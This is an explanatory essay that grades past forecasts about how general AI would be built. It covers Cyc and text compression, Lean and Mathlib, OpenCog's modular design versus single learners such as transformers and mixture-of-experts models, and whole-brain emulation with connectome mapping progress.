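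The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a program gives probability *p* to the character or word that comes next, an ideal code can store it in −log₂ *p* bits, which is also the measure of surprise in the surprise test. Suppose a text reads "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was greatly", and the next word is "saddened". A program that gives this word a probability of 1/2 needs one bit to store it, while one that gives it 1/1,024 needs ten. Over a whole encyclopedia, the better predictor produces the smaller file. Some of its advantage comes from spelling and grammar, but to improve further it has to use regularities in what people write about, such as which events sadden whom.

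Mahoney took the argument to its limit. A program with a perfect model of written conversation could answer questions by choosing likely continuations, because

P(answer | question) = P(question followed by answer) / P(question).

If a language model's probabilities matched those of human writers, its answers would be indistinguishable from theirs, and it would pass the Turing test without anyone having to enter facts by hand.

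Doubt was reasonable in 2006. The best compressors reduced the sample to about 18 million bytes, or roughly 1.5 bits per character. In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon had estimated from people's guesses that ordinary English carries around one bit per character. The comparison is rough because the Wikipedia file includes formatting codes, but it meant that programs with no visible understanding were already most of the way to human performance. A sceptic could conclude that compression mostly measured shallow patterns, though an enthusiast could reply that removing the last half-bit per character would require knowledge.

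Lenat's own objection, the fourth step of his argument, was that text omits common sense, so no amount of reading should reveal it. He often illustrated this with a pair of sentences by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and the second replaces "feared" with "advocated". That change makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Lenat maintained for decades that machines would need hand-coded common sense to solve such puzzles. By about 2020, trained language models were answering around 90% of the original set correctly. Some of those puzzles contained shallow clues, so researchers built a larger and harder collection, on which models at first did clearly worse than people. Later models closed most of that gap, but Cycorp published no score for Cyc to compare with theirs.

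Lenat seems to have been right that any single article leaves out common sense, but wrong that large amounts of text do too. Hardly anyone writes that dead people do not react to news. But in millions of stories, people stop reacting to things once they have died, and a network trained to predict the next word does better if its weights reflect this. No one has to give the network its first facts either. Early in training, it learns only which words are common. That helps it learn phrases, which in turn help it learn sentences.

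In a sense, the makers of language models apply Yudkowsky's renaming test at the outset, because they represent each word or word fragment as an arbitrary number. Shuffling those numbers before training would make no difference to the result, so what the models can do afterwards depends entirely on relations between the symbols. The blog reader made a good point about long messages. Cyc's 30 million assertions were a short message compared with the trillions of words in a modern training set.

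The bet on text prediction held up, but that grade applies only to the principle, because the contest did not lead to the systems of 2026. Its rules counted the program's size along with the compressed file's and required the program to run on an ordinary computer, which excluded giant networks trained on other text. Developers also had to add trial-and-error training to text prediction before their systems became good agents. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* later made a broader case for general methods over hand-built knowledge.

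### What became of Cyc

In 2016 Lenat called Cyc essentially done and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was developing a personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge and was talking to banks. It had also worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a particular heart procedure, and the system was supposed to return candidates with the chain of logic behind each choice.

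That service was useful, and language models still don't reliably provide explanations that a doctor can check line by line. The clinic project is also the best evidence that Cyc's common sense was reusable. Lenat said the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, but 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in the system. However, the doctors' questions had to be fairly formal, and in the version Cycorp's staff described in 2010, users assembled the final query by clicking on suggested fragments. Former employees said anonymously online that programmers often built the reasoning for a particular customer by hand. Anonymous complaints are poor evidence, and Cycorp published too little for anyone to settle the matter. The company stayed profitable for decades, mostly by doing what other makers of expert systems had done. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had ever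 shown general intelligence.

In his 2023 obituary of Lenat, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world built in. For Wolfram, the open questions were how to encode that knowledge and how to use it. Lenat's answer was a classic one that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised, at least in concept.

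The same year, Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of neural networks, argued for combining Cyc with language models. They argued that language models are fluent but unreliable, while Cyc can reason through many steps and show the steps it took. Cyc could check a model's output and reject falsehoods, or generate true statements to train the model on. The model could translate English into Cyc's formal language and propose new assertions for people to review.

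This was sensible engineering, but it came close to reversing Lenat's forecast. He had always held that a machine needs a large base of hand-coded common sense before it can read. Now he and Marcus acknowledged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood English better than Cyc did. Nobody had given either system such a base, yet Lenat and Marcus now looked to systems like these to help Cyc.

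Lenat's forecast failed. He was right that capable AI needs an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, but Hutter and Mahoney assumed the same thing, so this premise counts little in his favor on the surprise test. They disagreed with him about how AI would acquire that knowledge. His certainty made the error worse. If a follower of Lenat had given learning from raw text a one in fifty chance and an undecided observer had given it one in two, the follower's surprise at the outcome would have been −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.6 bits and the observer's 1 bit. Lenat's writings suggest that he would have given it less than one in fifty.

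The leading systems do depend on knowledge that people entered by hand, in English, when they wrote Wikipedia and everything else on the web. But Lenat's proposal was distinctive because it called for a formal language and a deliberate listing of what everyone knows, and the leading systems needed neither.

### Mathematics, where hand-coding survived

A stronger defence comes from mathematics and software. By 2026 AI systems were writing proofs of new theorems and of properties of widely used programs, and computers were checking those proofs step by step. The checking depends on formal knowledge that people began to write by hand. One prominent system for this is Lean, a language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Volunteers began building its main library, Mathlib, in 2017, and by 2025 it contained roughly 200,000 theorems, all based on exact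 definitions of concepts such as prime numbers and continuous functions.

A proof in Lean is a chain of inference like the one about Wellington, only much longer. The author writes a theorem and its proof in the formal language. A small core program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the results already in the library. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, however persuasive it looks. This makes a language model's unreliability much less harmful, because the model can produce a thousand bad attempts and people need only see the one that passes. The model can also learn from which attempts pass and which fail.

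The arrangement looks a lot like the one Lenat and Marcus proposed, with Lean in Cyc's place. It even has a kind of primed pump, since people wrote the first part of the library and machines now add to it. Hand-written formal knowledge did have a future in AI, despite Cyc's failure.

It doesn't make Lenat's forecast correct, though, because events happened in a different order. The language models learned to read from ordinary text, including formal code, rather than from Mathlib, and could then write in Lean's language. They could still discuss mathematics and write programs if every formal library vanished, but people would lose the best way to catch the models' mistakes. The libraries would be about as useful without the models as they were in 2017, when a human had to find nearly every proof.

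Mathematics also suits hand-coding unusually well, because a definition like that of a prime number has no exceptions, while nearly every rule of common sense has some. Lean also passes the renaming test, since if primes were called G1 and division G2 throughout the library, every proof would still work and the definitions would still determine exactly which numbers are G1. Hand-coding therefore did best in the one area Yudkowsky had exempted in 2008, when he allowed that Cyc might understand some simple mathematical objects.

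So the evidence supports a narrower forecast, that where people need certainty, someone will have to state in a formal language what counts as correct. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses what people meant. If a programmer asks for a proof that a sorting program returns a list in order, but forgets to require that the list contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Even when a machine drafts the formal statement, a person has to read it and decide whether it is the right one.

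This narrower forecast proved more accurate than the view that learning systems would make formal languages unnecessary. Lenat deserves less credit for it than the people who proposed formalising mathematics in particular. The *QED Manifesto*, published anonymously in 1994, called for a computer system containing all important mathematical knowledge. The forecast's success also doesn't change the comparison with Hutter and Mahoney, who had no reason to expect that better text prediction would make proof checkers obsolete.

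## OpenCog and the forecast that AI would be assembled from modules

Ben Goertzel wanted a machine that learned what it needed to know, whereas Lenat hoped people could type it in. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) quotes a talk in which Goertzel recalled that encoding so much knowledge by hand had "seemed absurd" to him even around 1980. But he doubted that any single way of learning would be enough, and he expected people to reach general intelligence by building several modules, each with its own job and design, and fitting them together with great care. Most of the researchers polled at AGI-09 also favoured some combination of methods.

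### Why one method seemed too few

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, stated the forecast most boldly in *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (Minsky, Singh and Sloman, 2004), a report on a two-day meeting about how to give machines common sense. He and his co-authors complained that AI researchers had split into camps, each hoping that its favourite technique would replace the others. They were sure that none would, and they expected powerful systems to use many techniques.

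They argued that different kinds of problem need different methods. Neural networks and statistics work well when many details each matter a little, as pixels do in showing whether a patch of an image is skin or cloud. Formal logic works better for checking whether a computer program is correct, which can depend on a single bit. Everyday reasoning about other people seemed to fall in between, so Minsky suggested using analogy and remembered cases for it. Two children playing with blocks meet all these kinds of problem within minutes, so a machine with common sense would have to recognise the type of problem, select a method and switch when the method failed. Minsky's design had six layers, from reflexes up to ideals. When some participants asked whether it needed so many, he replied that theories that still explained so little should have more parts.

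In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence. He called this "physics envy", because physicists look for one equation beneath many phenomena. He thought a mind was more like a body, where removing the heart kills the animal rather than just making it less efficient. His design had five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation), and he warned designers not to expect the upper levels to emerge by themselves from the lowest.

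He took much of this from evolutionary psychology. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby had argued since the 1980s that the mind is a collection of evolved modules, each specialised for a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces or noticing predators. Their best-known evidence came from a puzzle in which people must choose which of four cards to turn over to check whether an "if P, then Q" rule has been broken. Usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly when the rule concerns letters and numbers, but most do when it concerns cheating, as in "anyone who drinks beer must be an adult". Cosmides concluded that humans have a module for catching cheats, though critics explained the gap in other ways. Neurological conditions such as face blindness, in which damage to one region of the brain removes one ability and spares most others, also suggested that the mind has modules.

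Yudkowsky used a calculation to explain why everyone should have the same modules. If an eye needed five genes and each occurred in 20% of people, only 0.2⁵ = 1/3,125 of the population would have a complete eye. A complex organ can work reliably only if nearly everybody carries all its genes. He therefore told AI researchers to study this shared machinery instead of the small differences in intelligence between people.

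This was reasonable evidence about brains but weak evidence about machines. Evolution adds parts to whatever already exists, so it would probably produce a patchwork even if a simpler design could do the same work. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". He still advised anyone who simplified the human design to worry about leaving out something important.

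### Six kinds of memory

Goertzel's CogPrime was the most detailed plan of this type. He and two colleagues described it in a two-volume book of more than 1,000 pages, and *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) gave a shorter account. He and others were gradually building it in the open-source software OpenCog. The plan distinguished six kinds of memory and gave each its own way of learning or working.

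| Memory | What it holds | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and beliefs | Logic that attaches probabilities to statements |
| Procedural | How to do things | Breeding small programs: vary them, keep the best, repeat |
| Sensory | Sights, sounds and movements | A deep-learning network |
| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | An internal simulation of the world |
| Attentional | What deserves processing now | An artificial economy in which items earn and spend importance |
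| Intentional | Goals | The logic and the economy together |

Deep learning, the method behind the systems of 2026, has one row in this table, and its job there is low-level perception and movement.

Goertzel believed the technology of 2012 was already good enough for human-level AI. He thought the main missing ingredient was "cognitive synergy", which he called the "secret sauce". Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues defined it in *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* as "proactive and mutually-assistive feedback" between the processes that serve different types of memory. This means that a module that gets stuck should be able to get help from another.

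One task Goertzel set for characters in a computer game shows how this might work. A character wants an object on a high ledge.

1. The procedural module breeds programs for grabbing the object, and all of them fail in the internal simulation.
2. It passes the problem to the declarative module, which has stored the fact that another character once reached a ledge by building steps.
3. The logic infers that standing higher would help, and "get higher" becomes a new goal.
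4. The procedural module now has an easier problem. It breeds programs that stack blocks, and the simulation tests them.
5. If there are no blocks, the logic looks for other ways to get higher, such as a ladder, or suggests asking somebody tall.

Modules are hard to combine because each must be able to use what the others produce, and six modules form 15 pairs. OpenCog used a shared store called the Atomspace, a large network of labelled nodes and links that every module could read and change. Programmers then needed to connect each module only to the store, not to every other module. But they also had to find one format that suited logic, programs, goals and pictures, and Goertzel admitted that making such different components cooperate was "a tall order".

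### Virtual dogs and a rebuilt system

In 2007 and 2008 Goertzel's team used an early version of OpenCog to control dogs in a virtual world. The dogs learned new behaviour by imitation and reward, responded to simple English and explored on their own, but he considered them far less intelligent than real dogs. In 2009 and 2010 the team connected OpenCog to Nao, a small humanoid robot. He called the connection "extremely simplistic". Some components also had commercial uses, such as analysing genetic data.

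OpenCog's software fell furthest short of the plan in language. Goertzel wanted the system to learn to talk from experience, starting from some built-in rules, but OpenCog relied on a chain of separate tools. One parsed English sentences, another extracted the relations between their words, and a third, still unfinished in 2013, was supposed to turn those relations into entries in the Atomspace. The tool for generating English could produce only simple sentences.

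By about 2020 OpenCog had become too slow and too awkward to extend. Two developers had connected it to a deep-learning library and found that it could not keep up with the neural networks. The team started almost from scratch on a new system, Hyperon. Goertzel and colleagues described a prototype of its memory that held 300 million nodes and links on five servers. They said the two main challenges were giving the memory as much information as language models take in and making symbolic methods less brittle. Goertzel was still publishing on learning methods for Hyperon in 2024, as the references in *ActPC-Geom* (2025) show.

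Nobody completed CogPrime, so it never had a full test. Goertzel had written that a completed system, after some experience of the world, could plausibly reach human level, and that claim is still undecided. His diagnosis that AI lacked cognitive synergy is easier to grade, because other people went on to build far more capable systems without it.

### The forecast of a single learner

Jacob Cannell, an AI entrepreneur, argued for the opposite view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (June 2015). He wrote that genes supply the brain with learning machinery, a system of rewards and a rough layout, and that experience supplies nearly everything else. He expected AI to work the same way, with one general learner becoming a visual system if trained on images and a speech recogniser if trained on speech. He thought that simple designs combined with general learning might be the only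 practical route to general AI.

Cannell relied partly on experiments with ferrets. In 2000 neuroscientists reported that they had rerouted nerves from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That region developed edge detectors like those in the normal visual area, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. He also pointed to blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. Brain scans showed that they processed the echoes largely in regions that sighted people use for vision.

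Another of his arguments was that genes have too little room to describe a finished mind. A rough calculation supports him. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections:

6 billion bits / 100 trillion connections = 0.00006 bits per connection.

Genes therefore cannot specify the connections one by one, but they can specify rules that apply to millions of connections at once, so the calculation does not exclude inborn modules.

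A reader objected in the comments that specialised regions lie in much the same places in everyone, and that damage to them causes specific disabilities. Cannell answered that damage to a computer also destroys whatever software it has acquired. This is a good reply, because it makes face blindness compatible with both views. The ferret results are harder to reconcile with a strict version of evolved modularity. But the reader made a better point about deep learning, which needed a million sentence pairs to learn to translate and still did it worse than a person. Humans learn from much less, which suggests that they start with more built in.

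That point still stands, since a child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the early teens, while companies train language models on trillions. Cannell may have underestimated how much is innate in people, but his forecast about AI holds up because developers made up for the lack of innate knowledge with more data.

### Why a transformer counts as one system

Most leading models of 2026 are versions of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention adds some information from earlier tokens to each list, so that the list for "it" can include details of the noun that "it" refers to. A small network then transforms each list separately.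 After the last layer, the model uses the lists to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

A transformer's layers are parts but not modules, because engineers repeat one design and don't assign grammar to layer 20 or planning to layer 40. Training also treats the layers as a unit, working backwards from the error through all of them to calculate how each weight should change.

Specialised parts do form inside language models. In 2022, for example, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a model's attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. People discovered these heads after training had produced them.

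The backward calculation also works out how each part of the system contributed to an error, which CogPrime's programmers largely had to do themselves. If a virtual dog failed to fetch a ball, the fault might have been in its perception, its logic, its search for a program or the handover between them. In a transformer, training adjusts all the parts together, including the connections between them.

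OpenCog had little money, so its slow progress is weak evidence against modules. Google Translate is a fairer test, because Google is rich and had spent years improving a modular design. Its system combined separately built components, such as a table of phrase translations and a model of fluent output. In 2016 Google began replacing them with one neural network trained from end to end. When people rated translations of simple sentences, the network made about 60% fewer errors than the modular system.

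### Experts that nobody appointed

Many large models now use mixture-of-experts layers, which sound modular. Such a layer has many small networks, called experts, in place of a single feed-forward network, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model store more in its weights without doing more arithmetic for each token.

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, shows the proportions. It has 61 layers, and 60 of them use experts. Each of those has 384 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, plus one more that processes every token. An expert consists of three grids of weights, each 7,168 by 2,048. From these published figures we can work out the sizes:

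- One expert: 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million weights
- All experts: 60 × 385 × 44 million ≈ 1.02 trillion weights
- Experts used for one token: 60 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 24 billion weights

With attention and the other shared parts, the model uses about 32 billion weights per token, or roughly 3% of its total.

The router stores a list of 7,168 numbers for each expert. To score an expert, it multiplies that list item by item with the token's own list and adds up the products. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together, giving more weight to those from experts with higher scores.

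Moonshot's engineers chose the number and size of the experts and how many would work at once, but left training to determine what each expert would do. All 384 start with the same design and random weights, and they are trained together with the router. Planning the assignments by hand would have been impractical, since each layer has about 10¹⁶ possible sets of eight experts.

The name "expert" is also misleading. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model, it found that the router sent biology abstracts and philosophy papers to much the same experts. The router responded more to surface features, such as the indentation of computer code. The Allen Institute for AI later found clearer specialization by subject in OLMoE, a model with smaller and more numerous experts. In both models, the way text was divided among the experts developed during training.

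Minsky might have recognised the router, because he too wanted a mechanism that selects a way of thinking to suit the problem. But he expected it to choose between different kinds of method, such as logic and analogy, while the router's experts are all the same kind of network. Kimi K2.5 has one module in the older sense, a separate network for processing images, with 400 million weights, about 0.04% of the total.

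### Tools around the model

The software that companies put around a model is better evidence for the modular forecast. An agent may use a search engine to look up facts, a programming language to do sums, and files to keep notes on a long task. These somewhat resemble Goertzel's declarative, procedural and episodic memories. Proof checkers such as Lean are reliable in a way that the network is not. People designed this division of labour by building the tools and choosing which to offer. The model learned much of its skill in using them through training, which reinforced attempts where it called a suitable tool at the right moment.

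The parts are very unequal, however. A language model can still write, translate and reason from what it has learned without its search engine, but the search engine cannot do any of the agent's work alone. Goertzel and colleagues had considered using language models as specialised modules, comparable to reflexes or instincts, under the control of explicit knowledge and reasoning engines. But in the agents of 2026, the language model usually selects the next action and other software carries it out.

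Some of the designed software has also become less necessary. In 2024 a group at Princeton University built SWE-agent, which gave a language model special commands for viewing and editing code. A year later, members of the group released a version of about 100 lines that gave the model little more than an ordinary command line. They said models had improved enough that most of the special interface was no longer needed.

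### Teams of agents

Developers also divide large jobs among several agents. One may plan, others may write code, and another may review it. The agents are usually copies of one model, or of a few similar ones, with different instructions, so the planner could do the reviewer's job if a developer changed its instructions. The arrangement resembles a diagram of CogPrime, but CogPrime used different algorithms for different jobs.

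In many teams of AI agents, people define the roles. Engineers designed a research system that Anthropic described in 2025 so that a lead agent splits up a question and helpers search in parallel. On the company's own test, it did 90% better than a single agent. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on another test the number of tokens alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from more computation, so the result is only weak evidence that specialised roles help.

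Training can also produce the division of labour. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to create up to 100 helpers and assign each a task, without a predefined list of roles. This is very different from a designer giving each part of a mind its own algorithm.

### Grading the two forecasts

The forecast that general AI would need many specially designed parts failed. A reader who believed Minsky and colleagues would not have expected one network, trained mainly to predict text, to become good at translation, programming and medical questions. Their weaker prediction, that powerful systems would use varied resources, came true in that AI systems now use tools. It earns little credit, because hardly anyone would have doubted that computer programs would use other programs.

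Several of Goertzel's supporting claims failed too. He thought it important for a human-like AI to have senses and a body roughly like ours, and recommended raising it somewhat like a child, but language models acquired most of their abilities from text. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues still believed that human-level AI would "defy achievement" by systems centred on language models. That forecast is still undecided, but one of their reasons for it has weakened. They thought such models struggled to produce groundbreaking theorems because they mostly recycled existing knowledge, but by 2026 language models were proving new theorems.

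Cannell's forecast held up. *A Decade Later* (2025), a post by Vast.ai, the company he runs, said that progress since 2015 had validated his idea. Vast.ai has a stake in that claim because it rents out processors for training neural networks, but the claim was right. Cannell also suggested that developers raise AIs in simulated worlds without computers and keep them from knowing that they were in a simulation. This did not become the usual method, and companies instead trained their models on text full of references to computers and AI.

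Cannell also made his forecast late. By June 2015 neural networks had beaten other methods at image recognition and learned to play Atari games, and he cited both. Suppose he gave 90% to a single general learner, a well-informed observer that year gave 50%, and a follower of Goertzel gave 10%. Their surprise at the outcome would be about 0.15 bits, 1 bit and 3.3 bits. Cannell would score about 0.85 bits better than the observer, and the follower about 2.3 bits worse. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the modular view than for Cannell's foresight.

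### What Yudkowsky said about simple architectures

Yudkowsky has since claimed some credit for anticipating the success of simple designs. In a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". He took this as a hint that general ability does not need a separate part for each skill. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many narrow fields, and so would not have expected GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Yudkowsky added that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued for.

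Hanson and Yudkowsky's published debate does not clearly contain this forecast. Searching the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" does not find the argument, though he may have made it elsewhere. He did write that a machine could hardly do biology research at a human level without a mind that could also learn many other jobs. He compared a machine without that breadth to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. The outcome fits this well, since the models that help biologists can also write software. But this claim is about the range of an AI's abilities, and a machine with a hundred modules could satisfy it.

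He also thought that only a few insights, perhaps ten, separated the AI of the time from human level. A machine based on a few principles can still be complicated, as rockets are, so this was not necessarily a forecast of a simple machine. His earlier paper, from 2002, suggests he expected a complicated one. Yudkowsky thought a successful project would begin with a primitive general intelligence, but he warned that "primitive does not mean architecturally simple". He also considered intelligence without senses a bad approach that researchers had already tried without success. A reader who trusted that paper would not have expected GPT-3, which learned from text alone. Yudkowsky may have changed his mind by 2008, but the debate doesn't show it clearly enough to credit him with predicting a simple machine.

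Hanson was no clearer. He credited recent successes in AI to the integration of many small contributions, which suggests a patchwork. Yet he also predicted that the abilities of future AI would come mainly from vast content and computing power, with new architecture adding little, which describes a large trained network fairly well. Cannell quoted that prediction in 2015 to support universal learning, five years before GPT-3. Since each man's words can be read either way, neither can be graded on whether he predicted simplicity.

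## Two forecasts that started from the brain: copying it and learning from it

Between 2000 and 2016 the human brain was the only example of general intelligence available to study, and forecasters drew on it in two ways. Some expected engineers to copy a particular brain into software, cell by cell. Others expected engineers to borrow a few of the brain's principles, such as learning from reward, and design the rest themselves. Robin Hanson leaned towards copying, while Shane Legg based a series of detailed forecasts on borrowing. Ray Kurzweil's expectations fell between theirs.

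### How to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the fullest plan for copying. They wrote it after a workshop in Oxford that Hanson and about a dozen other people attended. The work has three stages:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Most workshop participants thought the images would have to show details 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick. A sheet of paper is about as thick as 2,000 such slices.
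2. **Interpretation.** Software lines up the images and follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice. It finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and estimates from their appearance how each one behaves.
3. **Simulation.** A computer works out, moment by moment, how every neuron responds to the signals it receives. Other programs supply a simulated body and surroundings.

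Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people could copy a brain without understanding how the whole produces intelligence, as long as they knew what each small part does and how the parts connect. In the same way, a careful scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read.

The plan requires what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, a level of detail below which the finer workings can be summarised without changing the result. Computers have such a level, so an engineer can make a new machine run an old machine's programs by reproducing its logic, without modelling the currents in its wires. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level. They also estimated how much the required computing power depends on where the level lies.

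| Detail included | Operations per second | Year a $1 million computer would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier year in each row is extrapolated from supercomputers and the later one from ordinary computers. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the middle row's level of detail was enough. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, later estimated a significant chance of it before 2064, if it was feasible. Neither document forecast that emulation would arrive before other kinds of AI.

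### Why Hanson expected copies first

Hanson did make that forecast, though he thought emulation was only slightly more likely to come first. In his 2008 posts, which he and Yudkowsky reprinted in their book, he called emulation the AI scenario he understood best. He compared it to moving old software to a new computer, where a programmer can write an emulator for the old machine and run all its programs without knowing how they work. The scanners, cell models and computers needed for emulation were improving measurably, while AI researchers had been looking for the principles of intelligence since the 1950s and nobody could tell how many were still missing.

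He added a second argument in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialty had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take between

20 / 0.10 = 200 years and 20 / 0.05 = 400 years,

whereas he expected emulation within about a century.

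This second argument was weak because it assumed that each specialty progressed independently at its own rate, whereas neural networks improved vision, speech recognition and translation within a few years of each other. A survey of specialists was also a poor way to detect such a change, since most of their 20 years of experience came from before 2012.

Most of the book describes the society that would follow. Anyone could copy an "em" like any other file, so employers would copy the few hundred most productive people in vast numbers. Competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. Typical ems would think about a thousand times faster than humans, and the economy would double every month or so. Ordinary humans would live on their investments, and the era might last only a year or two in calendar time. Hanson reached these conclusions by applying standard economics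 to workers with human minds and no biological limits.

No ems exist, so this forecast can't be scored yet. One of its premises, that a trained worker can be copied, already applies to AI, because a company can train a model once, at great expense, and then run thousands of copies. But copying only requires that the worker be software, whereas the crowded cities and the anxious, hard-working characters in Hanson's book depend on ems having human needs and personalities.

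### Kurzweil's middle course

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that researchers would have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected them to reverse engineer the brain by scanning it in ever finer detail, working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. He thought copying an individual's mind would follow in the 2030s.

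Like Cannell ten years later, he relied on the small size of the genome. He estimated that the genome, with its repetition removed, would take up 30 to 100 million bytes, about as much as a large computer program, and concluded that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. Biologists objected that the genome describes proteins rather than the brain itself, and that proteins build a brain only by interacting with one another, with cells and with the outside world. The objection is sound. A short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, so the genome's size is a poor guide to how long reverse engineering will take.

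Kurzweil's forecast was wrong about the route to AI, though a generous reader could count the language models of 2026 as the software he predicted. He expected that software to come from scanning brain regions and translating them into code, and none of the leading developers built a model that way. The brain did influence artificial neural networks, but mostly through ideas that were decades old by 2005, such as the layered processing that physiologists found in the visual system of cats around 1960.

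### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of human brain

Brain mapping still made real progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) reviewed five animals and is the source of most of these figures.

| Animal | Neurons | Extent of the wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, first in 1986 and about ten times since |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with tracing still under way |
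| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% |

Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* extends the fly maps beyond the brain to the entire central nervous system of one male, including the nerve cord. It contains 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project*.

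The human sample shows how much is left. It came from a patient's epilepsy surgery and produced 1.4 petabytes of images. At the same rate, a whole brain would produce

1.4 petabytes / 0.0000007 = 2 million petabytes.

Software found about 16,000 cells in the sample, but people had fully checked only 104 of them when the data came out. Each cell took more than three and a half hours to check. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years.

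Nobody would do it that way, because automatic tracing keeps improving. On the fly brain, automation cut human work from about 11 hours per neuron to 19 minutes within a few years. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to around $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for the mouse was similar, at $200 million to $300 million for the images and $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the tracing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map down to $86 billion.

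A wiring map also still has to be turned into an emulation. The best evidence that this is possible is a 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues. They took more than 127,000 neurons from a wiring map and treated each as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. They adjusted only one number, the strength of a synapse, to reproduce a feeding neuron's known response to sugar. The model's output matched 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming, which is evidence against the view that wiring is nearly useless without chemistry.

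Feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to stimuli, though, and the model leaves out learning, spontaneous activity and most chemical signals. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* sets a stricter standard. A simulated worm should respond to a poke or a flash of light as a real one would, and should keep behaving like a worm as the simulation runs. No simulation of any animal meets that standard, even though researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for 40 years.

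One reason is that the wiring doesn't fully determine where signals go. When researchers stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded the others, the signals across more than 23,000 pairs of neurons often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Some signals travelled outside the synapses, as chemicals that one cell releases and distant cells detect. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but reveals little about this chemistry.

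Sandberg and Bostrom named computing power and money for scanning facilities as the most likely obstacles. They now look wrong about computing power. A Chinese group has simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at roughly a hundredth of natural speed. The group had to estimate the wiring from coarse brain scans, so the network is the size of a human brain but doesn't copy any particular person's. In 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* described a similar simulation of the whole mouse cortex. The hardware for such work is arriving before the measurements needed to make it an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom did list whether anyone could infer a neuron's function from a scan among their main uncertainties, and that doubt proved more important than their computing estimates.

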